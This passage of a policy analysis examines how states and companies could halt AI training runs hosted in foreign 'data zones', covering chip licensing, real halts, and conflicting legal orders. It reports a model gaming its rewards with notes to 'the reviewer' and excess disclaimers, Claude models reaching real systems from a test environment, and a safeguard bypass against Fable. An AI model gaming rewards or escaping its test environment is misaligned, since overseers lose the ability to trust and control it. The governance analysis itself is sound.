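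The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. In a data zone this would solve part of the restart problem, because if H cut the electricity and the authority then refused new licences, the chips would stay unusable even after the power came back. The developer could still move its checkpoint to chips without the feature. Operators would dislike the rule because they would need a prompt reply from the authority to recover from every ordinary power failure.

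Withholding a licence is slower than opening a breaker. Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day for each block. If the authority stopped renewing them at a random moment, a busy chip would run for another six hours on average and twelve at most. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down lawful users, but these would make emergency halts slower. Either version would be too slow to stop an attack in progress but quick enough to halt a training run with weeks to go.

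*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes another design, in which each chip may perform a fixed amount of computation before it has to check in again, either digitally or through a person. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a chip can verify a licence locally, and someone can deliver renewals by hand to a site with no connection. A RAND proposal that Ansari discusses would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. That would ruin a training run, but 300,000 chips running at 1 per cent are equivalent, on paper, to 3,000 at full speed, which might still be enough to serve a finished model.

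Ansari classes hardware off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Counting from April 2026, when the study appeared, wide coverage would arrive between late 2031 and 2034. Barnett and colleagues also give controls inside the chip their lowest rating. A version in firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, could come sooner, but Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. Chips already in service, and any that Saudi Arabia buys now, would stay outside the system for years.

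### The chip makers' objections

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, opposes adding any means of disabling them remotely. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that its chips contain one. The company mainly argues that a hidden or built-in control that can turn off chips is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to take over. Nvidia's processors also run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so a mistake could do harm outside AI laboratories. The statement cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

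The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. That chip gave officials a way to read private messages, while a licence check would expose no data if it worked as designed. Legislators could also limit the requirement to large AI accelerators and exempt medical equipment. The worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie accepts that a thief who obtained the signing keys could license chips without limit, and that destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping distributed backups and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. These measures would reduce the danger, but a small group of people could still shut down a large part of the world's computing by mistake.

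Industry resistance to a milder measure, tracking chips' locations, has weakened in 2026. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in November, would require makers to verify the location of advanced chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible. His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

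On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). A Saudi provider renting Nvidia chips to AI developers in a virtual hub would presumably have to use the tool. American officials could then check whether the chips were where they should be, but Nvidia mentioned no way to turn them off in the announcement.

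For governments, the more serious objection is about who would control remote disablement. Ansari calls the main obstacle political, because many states would refuse to let one foreign authority switch off their computers. In the invented case, a licence controlled by the chips' country of origin would let that country stop the cluster, a power neither G nor H had agreed to share with it.

Several states could jointly hold the keys, and the signing rule would decide who can halt a run. If every renewal needs signatures from both G and H, either one can stop the cluster by declining to sign. That is useful in an emergency, but it also lets either state use that power as leverage in an unrelated dispute. If one signature is enough, the cluster keeps running until both refuse, which protects the company but lets one reluctant government keep a dangerous run going. Ansari rates this kind of shared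 control as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what the chips should do when a signatory does not respond.

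## The record of actual halts

Licence-controlled chips do not exist yet, so every halt so far has depended on people who already had some control over the system. Usually they worked for the company that ran it or for an authority that could punish that company. None of the halts described here took place in a data zone under foreign law, but such a halt might never become public. Estonia, for example, could switch off its own machines in Luxembourg without telling anyone. The evidence comes from ordinary data centres and company offices, and some of it applies to a zone better than the rest.

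### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

The broadest evidence is Perez's study of recorded AI harms. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, as it stood in May 2026. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure chosen in advance and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

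Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent of the total. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as unstopped. The 80 per cent therefore includes some systems that went out of service later.

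The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Private organisations and cloud providers together made 110 of the stops, and public authorities made 99. Automatic cutoffs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the smallest group. A typical case from the largest group is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist output. The 34 stops by platforms and cloud providers most closely resemble what could happen in a zone, where an operator might cut off a developer that rents its machines.

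Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In another 506, no one had the legal authority to stop it, and in the remaining 126 the technology to do so was missing. COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Researchers documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

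For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the proportions reverse. Authority was missing in 5 of the incidents involving these systems, and technology was missing in 30. But 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents, the kind most likely to run in a data centre. A robot that fails to notice a child needs better sensors, but an engineer can already end a process on a server, so the reversal is weak evidence about a training run.

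Of the 120 agentic incidents, 82 went unstopped. Something was missing in 35 of those, which leaves 47 in which someone could have stopped the system and didn't. Those people may have noticed too late or not realised that it was up to them. This result may matter more for a zone, because the host, the guest and the company each see only part of what is happening and could easily repeat the failure.

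Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, and changed five. Nobody measured how often the models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. That split also depends on a rule that classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though reliable screening for them is not technically feasible either. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many cases where someone quietly stopped a system before it did harm. The finding that people and institutions do most of the stopping should hold despite these problems, but the count of 506 against 126 might not.

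One of the official halts in the database concerns aircraft software. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, and the European regulator followed on 12 March. Neither waited for the United States, Boeing's home country, which had certified the aircraft and grounded it only on 13 March. A host state is similarly free to act on machines on its soil, unless it has given up that freedom in a hosting treaty. The American regulator lifted its order in November 2020, after setting out the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez finds no comparable procedure for returning an AI system to service.

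### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American directive of June 2026 is the closest real case to a guest state ordering its own company to stop a model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

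Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud, set off the halt. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies did the same that night or on Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

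After the calls had failed, a written order worked. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That threat is probably why the order worked, though Anthropic may also have spent the afternoon preparing. Perez found no stated legal basis, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two export-control provisions, and calls this use of them novel.

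The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, including inside the United States and among Anthropic's own staff. It did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

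A company can obey an order precisely only if its systems can separate what the order covers from what it doesn't. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in an afternoon, but stopping the copies of a model in one building should be much easier, since a developer knows which machines it is using. In the invented case, G could probably direct an order at the hub alone. The company might then serve the same customers from somewhere else, so G would have to decide whether it wanted to stop the hub or the model.

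The order worked through Anthropic's managers in the United States, who could withdraw the service wherever it ran, so no official had to enter a data centre and no other government had to agree. If G gave such an order, H would have no say, and any of H's ministries that used the model would lose it overnight and without warning.

The directive is much weaker evidence about training. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions stopping a training run or deleting the weights, and the company kept a complete model throughout. If officials had feared the model itself rather than its users, withdrawing the service would not have removed the danger.

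It is also doubtful that the danger justified the order. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security firm and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but the government disclosed no specific finding of its own.

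A state that acts within a day will often have to rely on one company's report about another. In a data zone, the operator might make that report, as Amazon did, because it rents machines to the developer and may notice trouble before either government does. But an operator can also be its customer's competitor or creditor, so officials would want a second opinion, and the June timetable allowed little time to get one.

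Restarting took far longer than stopping. Six days after the order, a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the Commerce Department who in the administration would decide whether Anthropic could restore access. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped Mythos's licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that this letter did not mention Fable. Lutnick could change the list at any time and bring the licence requirement back, according to The State of AI, a news site.

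Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for and addressing security risks. Officials had improvised a staged return much like the one aviation regulators use, with trusted users first and everyone else after a technical fix.

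In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. It complied under protest and gave the model first to a small group of partners. Perez attributes the government's influence to voluntary agreements that OpenAI had signed. But OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, and one of Axios's sources called the result a de facto licensing regime. A small host state could not count on such deference from a foreign developer unless the developer badly needed the state's electricity.

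### Pauses that developers chose

Developers stopped or delayed parts of their own work several times in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic on 31 August 2026, describes most of the company's cases. Several involve reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. A set of tasks together with its scoring rules is called an environment.

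| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Part of a reinforcement learning run, by returning to an earlier checkpoint | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training discarded |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month |
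| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Models had gained access to real computer systems during tests | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training more broadly | The attack on Hugging Face, or risks found in its next model | Two weeks |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | To improve security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

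The February case involved an actual training run. Engineers noticed that the model, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

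Outsiders would have been unlikely to notice. A rollback interrupts training only briefly, and the cluster then draws as much electricity as before, so H's meters would probably have shown nothing unusual. Anthropic published the episode about six months later. Any rule that requires a guest state to know about such events would have to make the company report them.

The April freeze stopped staff from altering the environments while Anthropic rebuilt the system that manages them, but it did not stop training as such. Someone had to recertify each repaired environment before another run could use it. During that month the company flagged problems in over 10 per cent of the environments it was using. The freeze suggests that a regulator's halt order could forbid one kind of training and leave the rest of the cluster working, provided that the regulator had experts who could distinguish that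 kind from others.

In the incidents that led to the summer pauses, Claude models reached real systems from an outside evaluator's test environment because someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic concedes that third-party tests like these were the main gap in its monitoring. The same weakness could appear in an extended hub, where the developer may depend on another firm's staff to configure the network correctly.

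Anthropic afterwards added an automatic stop to its own tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly finds itself online, a classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of built-in cutoff was the rarest in Perez's data. Neither G nor H could operate the stop, because it works inside the company's software, but either could require one before approving a hub.

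Accounts of OpenAI's pause differ. Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face. Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model. Both probably describe the same event. Axios's narrower account fits better with OpenAI's decision that month to isolate a model but continue developing it. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release over safety concerns, according to CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but this did not undo the model's training.

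Anthropic's latest delay affects a run that had not begun. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that moving the start from November to January would give the company time to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. A delay of this kind is the easiest halt, since there is no work to lose and no checkpoint to secure, and a host state could impose one just as easily by withholding approval for a hub until it was satisfied.

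*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the power to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would go further than H.R. 9917, which does not cover unfinished runs. Amodei does not want a general stop to AI development and considers one infeasible.

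In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism is fair, because in every case the company chose the reason, the scope and the date of the restart, and outsiders mostly had to take its word for all three. The pauses show that leading developers can interrupt reinforcement learning for weeks and then continue, so a company that received a halt order could not easily argue that a pause would ruin its work. They give no reason to expect a pause when a government sees a danger and the company does not, and officials who asked Anthropic for a pause on the morning of 12 June did not get one.

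### Power cuts at Amazon's Gulf data centres

The best evidence about a host state's physical ability to halt a run comes from the war in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, flying objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. The authorities cut power to two clusters, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026).

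AWS soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the drones to Iran. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

A local emergency service disconnected a foreign company's data centre on the day of the strike, and the company could not restart it without permission. The fire crew also shut off the generators, which a host cannot do by opening a breaker at a substation. Nobody reported a court order or named the legal power used, but it probably came from ordinary fire-safety rules.

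AWS, however, had reason to cooperate because its building was on fire. A company that wanted its training run to continue might lock the doors or refuse to show officials where the generators were. The legal position would also be different, since even the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg would have let firefighters in for such a fire. The Emirati crew cut the power because of the fire, not because of what the machines were computing, so the episode does not settle whether a host may cut the power because of a dangerous model. The reports also do not describe any of the sites, even the one in Bahrain, as operating under foreign law.

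A fire crew can also do damage by switching off a machine that somebody else runs. Perez describes a case from 2013, when firefighters in Quebec put out a fire in the engine of a parked oil train and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway instructed. The engine had been maintaining the pressure in the train's air brakes. With the engine off, the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. The Canadian regulator responded with rules on how to secure a parked train. H's officials could make a similar mistake at a hub if they did not know which hospital or tax office relied on it.

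The AWS disruption in Bahrain lasted about 50 days, from 2 March to 21 April, according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a record compiled by Pingoru, a company that tracks cloud services. AWS told customers to restore their work from backups elsewhere and to consider its data centres in the United States, Europe or Asia. *AWS Outage* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, gave Red Hat's customers the same advice and recommended Europe.

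According to a later AWS notice reproduced on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, most customers had re-established their operations in other regions. AWS also concluded that it could not restore data held only in one of the damaged parts of its Emirati network, the part where the fire crew had cut the power. The strike, fire and water probably destroyed that data, because a power cut alone rarely damages stored files.

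A frontier training run would be harder to move than ordinary cloud websites and databases. But if the host closed the building where a deployed model was running, the model's owner could load the weights in another region and keep running it there, much as AWS's customers did with their own systems.

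## Conflicting orders: companies caught between two states

In a data zone, one state could order a company to stop a training run while the other forbids it to stop. Anthropic and AWS did not face this conflict, because no government told Anthropic to keep Fable running in June 2026 and nobody ordered AWS to keep a burning data centre online. No known case of conflicting orders involves a training run, but companies have received them about trailers, pipeline equipment and office software.

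### Fruehauf, Dresser and Sensor

In the mid-1960s a French company, Berliet, ordered trailers and truck equipment that it meant to export to China. The supplier, Fruehauf-France, was also French, but Americans held most of its shares. The United States had an embargo against China, and once American officials began investigating the sale, the Fruehauf group told its French subsidiary to cancel the order. Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, reports that Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of the subsidiary's exports, that the damages would have exceeded five million francs, and that more than 600 French employees would have lost their jobs if the firm had collapsed.

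The firm's French directors, a minority on the board, went to court. The American directors replied that a judge had no right to interfere in the company's management. In 1965 the court put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary to carry out the sale. According to *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020), the United States then dropped its enforcement efforts against the parent, probably because the parent no longer controlled what its subsidiary did.

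The same conflict arose on a larger scale in June 1982, when the United States extended its ban on exports of American equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. The ban now also covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries and foreign firms using American technology under licence, even where they had already signed contracts. The European Community (1982) protested and called on the United States to withdraw the measures.

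France went further and requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, so that it would finish and deliver its compressors (Perlow, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, 1983). On 26 August French police supervised the loading of the compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. That afternoon the US Commerce Department cut Dresser-France off from all American goods and technical data. The department soon narrowed such orders to oil and gas equipment, but the commerce secretary still expected Dresser-France and three other European firms to lose between $75 million and $600 million each in sales over three years.

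Three weeks after the loading, a court in The Hague refused to give the embargo effect in a case against Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company in an American group. A French buyer had sued Sensor for goods that the embargo covered. The headnote of the published report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists possible grounds for applying American law abroad, including the company's nationality, the protection of the state and effects inside the United States. As Ruys and Ryngaert explain, international law bases a company's nationality on where it is incorporated, so having American shareholders did not make Sensor an American company.

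Companies also challenged the measures in the United States, but Perlow saw almost no chance of a swift or adequate ruling there. The dispute was resolved through diplomacy in November, when President Reagan dropped the sanctions and announced an agreement with the Europeans on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied three hours later that it was a party to the agreement.

If the company in the invented case ran its cluster through a subsidiary incorporated in H, a court in H could follow these precedents and disregard an order from G. But G has a much better argument than the United States had, because H has agreed to apply G's law in the hub. Neither France nor the Netherlands had agreed to apply American law to the companies concerned.

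### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A 2025 dispute in India is closer to a data zone because it concerned a running computer service. On 18 July the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft held 49.13 per cent. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that it had lost access to its own data despite fully paid licences. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law justified the suspension, and that it turned to an Indian email provider in the meantime.

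Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The judge recorded that the immediate grievance had been resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and left Nayara free to return to court (Rediff, 2025).

The court therefore never decided whether European sanctions could excuse a company for cutting off a customer in India. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* describes a withdrawal. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about continuing service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). It may have restored service because of those talks, the lawsuit,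 or fear of losing other Indian customers.

The lawsuit against Microsoft also gave Nayara no order against shipowners, and the EU's sanctions continued to deter them from doing business with it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut production because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

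### Compulsion, comity and blocking statutes

If one state forces a company to break another state's law, the company may plead foreign-state compulsion as a defence. American authorities have given companies little reason to rely on it. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that it would often succeed, and cite a 2019 settlement in which the US Treasury appeared to count a company's reliance on European law against it. In the same year, an American appeals court rejected the argument that foreign governments could bar their banks from giving information to the United States.

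A formal court order might improve the company's chances. When Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the oil company Petrobras to refuel Iranian ships, a source at Petrobras said the order reduced the risk of American penalties. A company that had a choice is in a weaker position. In 2019 a court in The Hague ordered Exact, a Dutch software firm, to keep supplying a distributor that sold its products in Cuba. Exact was presumably wary of the US embargo because it had a new American owner, but the court would not excuse the firm for a difficulty that its own shareholder had created. A judge might likewise refuse to excuse a developer that chose to build its cluster in H.

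Comity is a court's restraint out of respect for another state. The US Supreme Court described it in 1895 as something between an absolute obligation and mere courtesy. In *Litigating Data Sovereignty*, Woods stresses that comity does not forbid courts to issue orders with effects abroad, and may even lead them to enforce a foreign order. He also warns that states will tend to take physical control of local networks if their legitimate claims go unmet.

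Perlow lists the factors that an American court would traditionally weigh, including each state's vital interests, the hardship for the company, the nationality of the people concerned, where they would have to act, and whether the order is likely to work. When G orders a halt, the last three mostly favour G if its own engineers can end the job from inside G, but they favour H if a local technician must cut the power. A judge would probably need longer than the emergency lasted to weigh all this properly.

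A blocking statute forbids people to obey certain foreign orders. The EU's, adopted in 1996, bars European companies from complying with listed American sanctions laws and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. It binds American companies' European subsidiaries but not their European branches, although it does bind EU nationals who work in those branches. If H copied this rule and the company ran its hub as a branch, H's law would apply to the local technicians but not to their employer. The EU statute covers only the laws on its list, so H would also have to list G's AI law before the emergency.

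States seldom enforce these statutes. When Ruys and Ryngaert wrote, the only known public enforcement case under the European statute was against BAWAG, an Austrian bank that closed the accounts of a hundred Cubans in 2007 to ease its sale to an American investor. Austria dropped the case once the United States had granted an exemption. Canada has never prosecuted anyone under its similar order on Cuba, despite apparent violations, according to Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026). The paper also concludes that Canada could not use the underlying law to make American cloud companies refuse demands from the US government.

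China's version is broader. In May 2026 its commerce ministry issued its first blocking order, against American sanctions on five refineries. The order binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The ministry can fine Chinese companies and individuals that disobey, but the rules set no amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. Separate regulations issued in April allow restrictions on leaving the country, fines and possible criminal liability, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. A host with such rules could put heavy pressure on foreign engineers inside a hub.

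A company can ask either government for an exemption. Caixin Global's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) also mentions splitting the business so that no part has to obey both states. In a hub, this could separate the people who understand the model from those who can switch off the machines.

### When the state without physical control prevailed

The French cases suggest that the state that controls the territory wins. France, unlike the United States, could send police to the docks. But enough cases went the other way to show that this is not a general rule.

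Many European companies left Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, although the EU's blocking statute forbade them to comply. SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, dropped nearly all its Iranian customers. Deutsche Telekom, which the German state partly owns, cut off the phone and internet lines of Iranian banks in Germany, apparently to protect its American mobile business. A Hamburg court ordered the company to reconnect them, but on the ground that the banks had paid their bills. Ruys and Ryngaert think companies fear American fines and exclusion from the American market more than anything Europe is likely to do to them.

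In these cases the pressure came from a foreign market. A company's home state can usually apply more pressure, because it can also act against the managers personally. Some of the apparent violations in Canada were probably committed by local subsidiaries of American companies that obeyed the US government and ignored the Canadian one. The directive against Anthropic shows how quickly home-state pressure can work, though no other state opposed it.

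What the company has to do seems to matter more than where the machines are. French workers could finish and load the compressors at Dresser-France, but SWIFT's customers needed a service that depended on SWIFT's continued cooperation. Physical control is therefore much more useful to a host state that wants to stop a training run than to one that wants it to continue. The state can stop a run without the company's help by sending in police or cutting power at a substation, but it can hardly keep one going if the company's engineers walk away.

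The four conflicts below are variations on the invented case. Their outcomes are inferences from these disputes, since no court has ruled on anything similar.

### G orders a stop and H forbids it

Suppose G's regulator orders the company to end the run, but H wants the finished model for its own ministries and forbids the company to obey. G's order binds the company, its managers and its engineers in G, while H's binds the staff on site and any subsidiary incorporated in H. The company can object that H promised to apply G's law in the hub, but that objection may not protect a technician whom H's police are questioning.

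An engineer in G can end the job with one command. H can prevent this only by cutting the network links first, which would leave the job running. H could then appoint an administrator, as the French court did. But an administrator at the hub would need passwords and people who could repair a cluster that may break down every few hours.

If the company disobeyed G, it could face fines, which would accumulate daily under a law like H.R. 9917, and its managers could face criminal charges. If it disobeyed H, that state could cancel the hub's approval, seize the chips and, if it had rules like China's, stop the company's staff from leaving the country. Customers in H might also sue for damages.

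The company would most likely obey G, where its managers live and most of its assets are, and the run would stop within minutes of the command. H would still have the building and perhaps a checkpoint. H might eventually restart the run with its own experts, so G should want the local copies locked before H learns of the order. The outcome could be different if the company got most of its money from H.

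### H orders a stop and G forbids it

Suppose H orders a halt because it fears an attack on its own networks, but G considers the model vital to its defence and forbids the company to stop. H's order binds the operator and the staff on site, as far as the treaty allows, while G's order binds the company at home.

Even if no one obeys its orders, H can cut off the site's electricity and fuel. That would probably end the run within a day or two at most, and G can't send anyone to reconnect the supply.

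The company is legally safest if it does nothing. G could hardly punish it for a power cut that H carried out, but engineers who ended the job themselves would have to plead compulsion in G. On-site staff who obstructed H's officials would risk arrest. The company therefore has a reason to wait for the power cut instead of halting the job cleanly in software.

H could face a claim for compensation under the treaty, and G could hold back future chips or other exports. These threats might make H restore the power, though probably not soon. The pipeline dispute took almost five months to settle after the United States extended its sanctions. Meanwhile, G would have good reason to help the company resume the run on another cluster.

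### Both order a stop but disagree on keeping the weights

Suppose G requires the company to preserve the weights for investigators, as H.R. 9917 would, while H orders it to delete every copy. The company can stop the run without disobeying either state, but it cannot obey both orders about the weights.

H can seize or destroy the drives in the hub, but it can't reach a backup in G. The company could be prosecuted in G for destroying evidence if it deleted the files, and it could be fined or lose its hub in H if it kept them. A cautious lawyer would advise keeping the files, because the company can still delete them later but can't recover them once they're deleted.

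G would probably prevail, because preservation requires only one copy, while deletion requires finding them all. The company might lock an encrypted copy in G, wipe the drives in the hub and ask H to accept that. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* recommends a similar approach to companies caught between Chinese and American law. They can apply to China for an exemption or to the United States for a licence.

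If the host state (H) wanted to keep the model weights and the state whose law applies in the zone (G) wanted them deleted, H could seal the building and take the drives. G's best response would be to make the company destroy the encryption key, which should leave H with unreadable files.

### The operator wants to stop and its local partner refuses

This conflict can begin without an order from either state. Suppose the company from G operates the cluster, and a firm from H owns the building, employs the technicians and earns a fee for every hour of computing. The company sees signs of danger and wants to stop the training run. The firm thinks the danger is exaggerated and refuses.

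At first, only their contract binds the company and its partner. The company's engineers control the software, and the partner's technicians control the doors and circuit breakers. The company can end the job without anyone's permission, so the partner's refusal matters only if the partner can lock the company out or restart the run.

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, shows how such a dispute can escalate when courts in two countries get involved. Court-appointed officials oversee Nexperia in the Netherlands. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that the company has sued its owner, its former chief executive and its own Chinese subsidiary. In China, a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked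 assets* (2026).

In November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The ruling still hurt Wingtech's shares, which fell 8.6 per cent on 16 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech says Nexperia officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, though the officials deny planning to divide the company.

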